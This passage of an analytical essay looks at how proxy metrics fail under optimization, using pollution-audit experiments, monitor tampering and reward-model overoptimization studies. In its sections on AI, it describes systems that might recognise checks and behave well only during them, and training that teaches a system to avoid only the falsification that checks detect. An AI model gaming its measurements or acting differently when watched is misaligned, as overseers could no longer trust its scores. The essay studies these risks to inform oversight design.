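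People's stated preferences are also a proxy. Someone may ask for serious news and then be happier with football. The two studies' findings also differ on one side effect. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might show people more of what they already agreed with. In the other study, the young adults' own feeds contained about as many opposing views as the engagement feed. Those young adults said they wanted political variety, and 30 per cent of those interviewed were independents, so the group may not be typical.

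There is less evidence that feeds change the people who read them. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulation of Reddit's popular feed. Lower posts got about 40 per cent less engagement, though participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. A ranking system therefore increases engagement with whatever it puts first, and if it treats clicks as a sign of interest, it learns partly from its own decisions. But position didn't change how participants judged the posts' relevance, trustworthiness or quality. This is slight evidence against Russell's claim, although a simulated feed can't show the effects of years of use. The Twitter audit is also evidence against the extreme version of his claim, since users whose preferences the algorithm had fully reshaped would presumably have liked what it showed them.

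Personalized ranking can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalized rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains over a uniform list of bestsellers. The same review describes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits the gap between what tempts people and what serves their long-term interests. Shopping may be the safer case because a purchase costs money, while a click takes almost no effort.

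These cases can be hard to tell apart. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the company's recommender adds compared with other plausible algorithms. It says higher retention should reflect some benefit to customers, but makes no precise claims about their welfare because the same choices could have several explanations. If a company records mainly engagement, its records won't show a gap between engagement and welfare, so the lack of visible damage is weaker evidence that there is none.

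Where people measure welfare, they can improve a recommender through ordinary correction. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two randomized field experiments on systems that recommend vacancies to job seekers. The first tested whether people respond better to a ranking based on both their preferences and their chances of being hired than to one based on either alone. The researchers used the results and a formal model of job seekers' welfare to design new algorithms for the second experiment, including one that added information about preferences and applications to a system that predicted hiring.

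Nothing comparable forced social media companies to change. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces were arguably too weak to align the companies' revenue with the public good, that competition from TikTok made feeds rely more on recommendation, and that regulators were slow to act. They explain this by comparing social media with transport. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a feed is much harder to trace, and researchers still disagree about how much there is. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades people didn't hold car makers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

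## The case that the conditions can be built on purpose

A third position is that people can build the five conditions before something goes wrong, since they have already built many of them, including independent price indices and household surveys of child deaths. The pessimistic case treats the conditions as circumstances that AI will remove, and the optimistic case relies on people to repair them after a failure.

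Economists have tested whether institutions can make a corrupted metric accurate by changing the rules around it. Much of the evidence concerns pollution, where readings can be checked against a second instrument.

### What a designer can do in advance

Manheim gives the most general advice, which is that designers should imagine how they would game a metric before adopting it. He calls this pre-gaming and likens it to a *pre-mortem*, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and works out why. But writing a rule against every loophole found this way can also do harm. If a school measures the hours a teacher spends in class, teachers may neglect to plan their lessons. If the school then requires set hours of planning as well, teachers can no longer spend their time on whatever their own pupils need most.

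Designers can also make a metric harder to game by not letting people know in advance exactly how they will be scored. Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, choosing it after the event, or announcing several measures and drawing their weights at random. Exams already work partly this way, since pupils know the subject but not the questions. All of these methods weaken the link between people's actions and their rewards, so people may try less hard or feel unfairly treated. Over time, people also work out what a secret metric contains from who gets rewarded, so it works best if the institution uses it once and then replaces it, as schools do with exam papers.

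Another way to reduce the pressure is to reward people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest possible score. A salesperson with a fixed target has less reason to harass customers. But a limit can turn into a target. Manheim describes a rule that capped the hours airline crews could work. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible, so crews may now be more overworked than before. Even a measure meant only for diagnosis can become a target. Researchers developed Britain's phonics check to find children at risk of reading problems, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

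Manheim supports this advice with argument and examples but doesn't measure how much each remedy helps. He does describe how each might add expense or reduce speed, simplicity or fairness, and nearly all of them have at least one of these drawbacks.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat produces about a fifth of the country's manufacturing output and has some of its most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. An outside auditor visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

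The system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate and have their reports on other plants voided.

But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

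Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of these to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

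- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. These were *back-checks*, meaning second, unannounced measurements used to test the first. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
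- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. The researchers didn't warn the auditors, pass the results to the regulator or use them to set pay, so they could see how auditors behaved when not expecting a check.

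Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 56 per cent, so auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. For particulates, they reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent. They reported 73 per cent of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks found 19 per cent in that range. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because reporting a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one.

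The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to roughly 5 per cent. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. But the audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This is the experiment's best evidence that people can build honest measurement, because the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

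A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which made an accurate reading a serious threat only to very dirty plants. The regulator used its harshest sanctions, closure warnings and disconnection, in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times over.

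The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

#### Why the parts may need each other

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because the researchers tested them only as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, plants would choose their auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it.

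An auditor who cares only about money will refuse a bribe *b* if *pL* is greater than *b*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the money the auditor would lose if caught. Suppose a plant offers 10,000 rupees and back-checks catch one false report in five. The auditor will refuse if *L* is more than 50,000 rupees, which is little more than the fee for one audit. If getting caught costs nothing, back-checks won't deter this auditor, however many there are.

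Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, pollution reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers didn't randomize that change, so something else might explain the jump. The bonus formula was also a new metric with its own weakness. As published, it averages how far an auditor's readings fall above or below the back-checks, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could have looked accurate.

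### Whether the reform lasted

Accurate audits had an influential supporter in Gujarat, the state's Pollution Control Board. Duflo and colleagues report that the board approached them in 2009, having recognized that the audits were unreliable. Industry wanted to scrap the audits and went to court, complaining that the board never followed up on the reports, but lost. The new system paid auditors well, which gave them a reason to support it, and more volunteered than it could use.

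3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The revised scheme assigns auditors to plants at random, pays them a predetermined fee, and has academic experts recheck their work. 3ie's description doesn't mention the accuracy bonus, so the state may not have adopted everything the researchers tested. 3ie credits the reform to unusual local circumstances, including court supervision, citizen activism and broad agreement that the old audits weren't working.

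3ie last updated its account in 2019, and the account gives no later figures for false reporting or pollution. The experiment shows that a well-designed system can make auditors much more honest for two years, and the system's adoption shows that a government may want one, but neither shows that the auditors stayed honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the back-checkers started to collude with the auditors.

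### Replacing the people who report

A government can also try to automate reporting. Chinese city leaders have been responsible for environmental targets since 2005, and many people suspected local officials of tampering with the air quality figures. The central government introduced automatic monitors as part of its "war on pollution".

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared air pollution readings from just before and just after monitoring became automatic. The air is unlikely to change much overnight, so a sudden jump probably comes from the measurement. Using 654 of these comparisons, called regression discontinuity designs, they found that reported PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, earlier reports had been about a quarter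 too low.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. A new instrument can read higher than an old one without anyone having cheated, but that wouldn't obviously cause this pattern. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, looked for a similar jump in aerosol optical depth, a measure of particles in the air that satellites can record. They found none in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so the air probably hadn't become much dirtier on those days.

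The false figures had probably harmed people. Once monitoring became automatic, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, which suggests that residents had been buying too little protection.

#### How cities won over the new measurers

Officials soon found ways to tamper with automatic monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, report that some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

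In 2016 the central government transferred the operation of nearly 1,500 stations from the cities to six private firms. The arrangement was much like Gujarat's. The central government selected and paid the firms, and assigned each one cities scattered over several provinces to make close ties with local officials harder to form.

After the reform, city governments became much more likely to reward the firms that ran their monitors with other public contracts. The probability rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 per cent, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell, but satellite measurements didn't change. Enforcement against air pollution also dropped for firms within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in cities with these contracts,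 collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement from the reform.

Independence therefore depends on more than who pays for the measurement. The central government could have barred the firms from other contracts in the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that firms might then have been unwilling to bid. An auditor in Gujarat who hoped for consulting work from a plant would face the same temptation as these firms.

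### What the instrument doesn't cover

An optimizer can exploit where and when an instrument measures, even if nobody tampers with the instrument or wins over the people who run it. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, studied factories near the government's water monitoring stations on major rivers. A station detects only what enters the river upstream of it. After 2003, the readings helped determine which local officials won promotion, and officials began to regulate polluters just upstream of a station more strictly than those just downstream.

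As a result, the upstream polluters emitted over 57 per cent less than those just downstream, measured by chemical oxygen demand, a common indicator of water pollution. Their productivity also fell by more than 24 per cent, because they spent money on cleaner equipment that didn't increase their output. They paid higher emission fees despite emitting less. The difference appeared only after 2003, and it was not significant where local leaders had no prospect of promotion.

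The gap was especially large at automated stations. He and colleagues infer that officials had been manipulating readings at the manual ones. Once that became harder, officials had to clean the water, and they concentrated on the water the stations measured. This was still an improvement, and national industrial emissions of the same pollutants began to fall after 2003. But accurate readings from one stretch of river can make the whole river look cleaner than it is.

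Optimizers can do the same with time. In the United States, many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. This is in large part to save money, since a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and about $41,000 if it measures every day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored days with the other five. Air around these sites had 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days, a difference about as large as the average one between weekdays and weekends.

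That difference is small on average, but it was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal standard, which is when an error matters more. There was almost no difference when the county's air had recently been good, and none at sites that measured every day or sites whose monitor had closed. Cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking people to pollute less on monitored days, so Zou suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

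Some local governments may switch off their air quality monitors when they expect high pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when a county's own forecasts predicted bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

If pollution were measured on random days, nobody could plan around the schedule, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would cost more to administer. In Gujarat, the back-checks were unannounced, so plants couldn't prepare for them. Auditors still arranged ordinary audits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day of the visit.

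In both countries, researchers used satellites to detect the gaming of air monitors. The satellite readings served as a *held-out measure*, an indicator that people watch but never use as a target or a training signal. City leaders had little reason to influence these readings because their careers depended on the ground stations. If regulators began to punish people for satellite readings, people would have more reason to game them. The satellite Zou used passes over at about 10:30 every morning, so polluters could learn its schedule too.

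### What carries over to AI

Rules that change how people behave should carry over to AI fairly well. AI developers are companies, so their audit rules could follow Gujarat's in assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and back-checking their work. The rules could also restrict other business between the auditor and the developer.

It is less clear how such rules would work when the optimizer is an AI system. The auditors and officials in these studies had incomes, certificates or promotions to lose, and many of them changed their behaviour when the incentives changed. In the bribe calculation, *L* was high enough to matter to them. An AI system has no audit fee to lose. Developers can penalize it during training when it fails a back-check, and this may work, but the system may learn to avoid only the kinds of falsification that the check detects. A back-check used in training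 also can't serve as a held-out measure, so developers would need separate checks to find out whether the training had worked.

The chance of getting caught, *p*, could also be lower. Gujarat's auditors couldn't tell in advance which of their readings the colleges would repeat. An AI system that could recognize checks might behave well only during them, much as American counties had cleaner air on monitored days.

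The human optimizers also never outpaced the people checking them. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and procedures, so the colleges could easily test whatever an auditor reported. Even then, finding and fixing weaknesses took years. Gujarat introduced its audits in 1996 and revised them in 2015. The Chinese reform that led cities to win over their monitoring firms began in 2016, and Fisman and colleagues published their analysis ten years later. A fast AI system could exploit a similar weakness many times before anyone documented it, so its designers would have to find more such weaknesses in advance.

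In some ways, AI may be easier to check than a factory. To repeat a reading in Gujarat, a college had to send staff to a plant to collect samples, and the researchers did this for only one reading in five. An evaluator with access to an AI system can run it thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a human auditor. Daily monitoring roughly doubles the cost of an American air quality site, while recording everything a program does may cost fairly little.

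These conditions still depend on someone wanting accurate measurements. Gujarat's regulator wanted audits it could use, and China's central government wanted to know what its cities were hiding. A company that profits from a flattering score has less reason to pay for a back-check. Governments may lose interest too, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about states that no longer depend on their citizens. Cost alone needn't prevent reform, at least for factories. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly to people who lived with the pollution and had no say in who audited the plants.

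## How much optimization a proxy can bear

The reforms in Gujarat and China made readings more accurate, but they only had to withstand human optimizers. If every proxy fails under enough optimization, the five conditions can only delay the failure, and a fast AI system would shorten the delay. If some proxies remain reliable under any amount of optimization, people have good reason to find and protect them.

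Researchers have studied this question with simple mathematical models. The models' assumptions are explicit, so anyone can ask whether a particular metric meets them, though none of the models describes a real institution.

### When gaming costs less than honest work

The simplest approach is to compare the effort of really improving things with the effort and risk of gaming the proxy. The model here is invented for illustration. Suppose an optimizer can raise the proxy by a given amount either through real improvement, which takes effort *r*, or through gaming, which takes effort *g*. Gaming also brings a penalty *F*, measured in the same units, if someone detects it, which happens with probability *p*. The expected total for gaming is *g* + *pF*, so the optimizer does better by gaming when *p* is below (*r* − *g*)/*F*.

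If *r* is 10, *g* is 4 and *F* is 20, the threshold is 0.3, so gaming is the better choice whenever checks catch fewer than three cases in ten. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of real improvement, *r*, to 5 and the cost of gaming, *g*, to 1. The threshold drops to 0.2, so a lower detection rate is enough to deter gaming. The cost of gaming fell by a larger proportion, but the threshold depends on the difference between the two costs, which shrank from 6 to 4. If AI had reduced only the cost of gaming, the threshold would have risen to 0.45.

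AI may also make gaming harder to detect. If the probability of detection, *p*, falls to 0.1, gaming costs 3 on average, which is less than the 5 that honest work costs. If better checks raise *p* to 0.3, gaming costs 7, and honest work is again the less costly option. The five conditions affect these quantities. Outcomes that are hard to fake raise *g*, the cost of gaming itself. Independent measurers raise *p*, and the penalty *F* matters only if someone has the authority to impose it.

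For an AI system, *F* is a deduction from its reward during training. Developers can make this deduction as large as they like, whereas a regulator can't take more from an auditor than the auditor has.

Large penalties cause problems, though, when checks flag honest work by mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, honest work costs *r* + *fF*. In the AI example with *p* at 0.3, a false alarm rate of 0.2 raises the cost of honest work to 9, so gaming again costs less, at 7. Increasing *F* doesn't help much when *p* and *f* are close.

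The same arithmetic shows why training against back-checks may teach a system to avoid only the gaming that the checks detect. Suppose a second way of gaming costs 3, and checks catch it one time in twenty. Including deductions, its average cost is 4, which is less than the 5 for honest work. The deductions end when training does. The system keeps the habits it learned, and any legal penalty falls on the company that built or used it.

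The cost comparison assumes an optimizer that weighs its options, but much AI training doesn't do this. It produces many candidates and keeps the ones with high scores, so it can end up gaming a proxy without any intent to do so.

### Selecting on a score that contains errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. They select the fraction *α* with the highest proxy scores from a large set of options, such as research papers, policies or possible settings of a neural network. A smaller *α* means more optimization pressure. In most of the cases they study, the error is independent of the goal, so knowing an option's true quality doesn't help predict the error in its score.

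An option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 LessWrong post, explains that if true value *G* and proxy error *ξ* both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score still brings a fixed amount of true value on average. That amount is half a point when *G* and *ξ* have equal spreads. Stronger selection therefore keeps increasing true value, although true value rises more slowly than the score.

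Other distributions behave very differently, depending on how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose an option's goal value and error add up to a score of 8. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 4 and 4 is about 8,000 times as likely as a split of 1 and 7, because a 7 is so rare. But if the likelihood of a value *x* falls off like 1/*x*⁴, the uneven split is about 27 times as likely as the even one. Distributions like this, in which extreme values are fairly common, have *heavy tails*. With heavy tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, and usually from the error if its tail is heavier.

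El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two ways a proxy can stop working. Under a *weak* Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated among the top options, so more selection is useless. Under a *strong* one the correlation turns negative, and more selection does harm. They worked through several combinations:

| True goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Correlation fades very slowly, and true value keeps rising |
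| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Correlation turns negative |

The fall in the third row happens because worse options need larger errors to pass the cutoff, and when errors follow a power law, those that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Suppose only options scoring at least 4 survive. A worthless option (*G* = 0) needs an error of at least 4, while an ideal one (*G* = 1) needs an error of at least 3. If the likelihood of an error of size *x* falls off like 1/*x*^3.5, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by two thirds of the threshold. The worthless survivors therefore score about 6.7 on average and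 the ideal ones 6, so picking the highest scorers among the survivors will tend to select the worse options.

When a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy may gain nothing, but on average the chosen option is no worse than one picked at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but its most extreme errors occur on the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the chosen option falls without limit.

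Tampering can easily produce this kind of dependence. In Christiano's law enforcement example, intimidating citizens makes them less safe and also reduces complaints, so complaint counts overstate safety most when policing is worst. The independence assumption therefore excludes the case that worries pessimists most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and sorts the effects by severity.

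#### How selective is too selective

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit for proxies with heavy-tailed errors. If *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options, keeping a smaller fraction of top-scoring options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would consider high, the limit is about the top half. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, and a developer who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best one would need about 0.9999995.

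This limit is probably too strict for many proxies. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with a power law for both goal and error, the trouble began only when selection reached about one option in four million. But the formula explains why a metric can work well when an institution uses it to shortlist half its applicants, then fail when a program uses it to choose one candidate from a million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The test used to choose the recommender's settings underestimated this effect, though its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores. The best of 100,000 settings had a true score of 56,539, while the setting that did best on the test had a true score of 986, less than 2 per cent as high. They don't treat this as evidence about real recommenders, but it shows how badly testing on fixed data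 can mislead when a system changes the people it serves.

It is hard to tell which kind of error a proxy has. Extreme errors are rare, so a modest sample of past readings may contain none. Averaging several measures reduces the typical error, but the error in the average still has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among the individual measures.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the same reasoning to asking an AI system for research plans and keeping the ones people rate most highly. If raters occasionally make enormous mistakes and excellent plans are rarer than those mistakes, strict selection does no better than picking a plan at random. If the mistakes are reliably small, strict selection works. The post acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume rating errors are independent of a plan's quality, since ambitious plans are probably harder to judge. It also notes that ambitious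 work isn't always harder to judge, since a computer can efficiently check a formal mathematical proof however clever it is.

### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without measurement error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

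Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Each starts at 4, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to maximize only the sum of revenue and engagement quality. If the system uses up the spare resources first, it can raise those two to about 5.8 each, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise them further only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. When both of those reach zero, revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each. The proxy has then risen from 8 to 14.1, but true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

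Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy reaches its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of something it was told to maximize.

That needn't be a disaster, but they also prove conditions under which it must be. One condition, compactness, concerns the set of states that resources allow and that reach at least some chosen level of true utility. It roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leaves the set. For example, no amount of revenue could make up for letting well-being sink indefinitely. If compactness holds and some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, optimizing a fixed proxy eventually pushes true utility below the chosen level, whatever it is.

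#### Neth's criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth considers a world with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The best state has about 3.3 of each, for a total of about 6.6. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reduces beauty to zero and ends with a total of about 4.2.

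Whether that counts as harm depends on the starting point. If the world starts with 3 of each, its total drops from 6 to 4.2, but if it starts with 2 of each, its total rises slightly, even though the proxy is incomplete and compactness holds. The loss is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness is therefore too weak a condition to guarantee harm.

It is also too strong, because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Neth thinks it is obvious that proxies can fail even with such a limit, and shows that the happiness example still goes wrong if true utility is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

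Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best possible state keeps some of a feature the proxy leaves out. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, though it might improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds when a feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and losing it entirely would make the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to everything else. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

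Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging a real metric, because people can often tell whether a metric meets it. Most people would say that no exam result could make up for pupils learning nothing outside the exam, and that no fall in reported crime could make up for citizens being too frightened to speak. Many familiar metrics therefore probably meet the condition.

The result describes only where unlimited optimization ends, so it doesn't mean those metrics will fail. Neth acknowledges that the result doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. A health ministry trying to reduce child deaths runs out of money, staff or political support long before it strips every other service to the minimum. The worry is that AI might push a proxy closer to the limit than any ministry could.

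One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to a different assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that improving one attribute always uses up resources. The commenter's counterexample was someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and could be better off in every way by moving to their bed. Real institutions have many improvements like this, and a capable optimizer would find some of them. The objection weakens the model as a description of early optimization, when there is still waste to remove, but matters much less after that.

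Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid harm if they can keep changing the proxy. The process reaches the best possible state if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and everything else stays fixed. Neth points out that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy, but this protects people only if they notice the decline in time.

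### What happened when researchers turned up the pressure

AI developers can test some of these ideas directly because they can control how hard they optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far OpenAI's GPT-3-era language models could optimize a reward model before the results got worse.

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher. Then they optimized against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

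In one method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy rates highest. They measured optimization pressure by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true reward followed the formula

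*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy (this *α* has nothing to do with the fraction kept in the previous model). The *α* term represents the gain from optimizing, and *β* determines how quickly the gain reverses.

For example, with made-up values of 1 for *α* and 0.1 for *β*, the true reward rises to a peak of 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls until the entire gain is gone at *d* = 10. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, while the experiment stopped at 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the later results well, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to data already collected.

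Another method, *reinforcement learning*, adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. The true reward again rose and then fell, following *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so *d* can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods.

Larger reward models and those trained on more data held up better under optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model bigger had little effect. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same *d* as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable system automatically games a proxy more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

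#### Why the true reward fell

Simple noise can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors the true reward would have kept rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues think that optimization pushed answers outside the range the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words had stopped helping.

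In his 2018 post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls this *extremal* Goodhart. He thinks careful developers can mostly avoid it by limiting optimization and checking with an outside measure before entering unfamiliar conditions. He is more worried about *causal* Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal. A government that kills birds because they eat crops may lose more crops to the insects the birds used to eat. Manheim expects AI systems to make such mistakes mainly after deployment, because tests usually take place in simple settings where people already understand the causes.

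The experiment leaves out some of the most important problems. The gold standard was itself a model, so the results can't show what happens when human raters misjudge what they want or prefer answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once systems could.

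#### A newer test

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

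They first derived a limit from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve. If *σ* is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence (so *K* = *d*²), *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

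The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. At first that is *K*, so more optimization can help. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), the data sets the limit, and no method of using the same data can raise it. Extra data helps less and less. If *p* is 1 per cent, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the data limit only from about 2.3*σ* to 4.2*σ*.

The experiments broadly matched the theory. The highest true reward that each proxy could produce grew in proportion to √(log *M*), which fitted far better than *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well, so those results don't establish the exact formula. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

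The practical advice is to limit optimization according to the available data, but that limit grows slowly as data is added. A developer can increase the search a thousandfold by buying more computing time. Keeping the proxy reliable under the extra search requires far more new comparisons, and if those have to come from people, they can't be produced as quickly.

The newer test still used a model as the true reward. Its second optimization method approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, without training a language model. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real training for later work. But they cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in training methods with no separate reward model, so the pattern isn't limited to one technique.

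### Whether failure is the default

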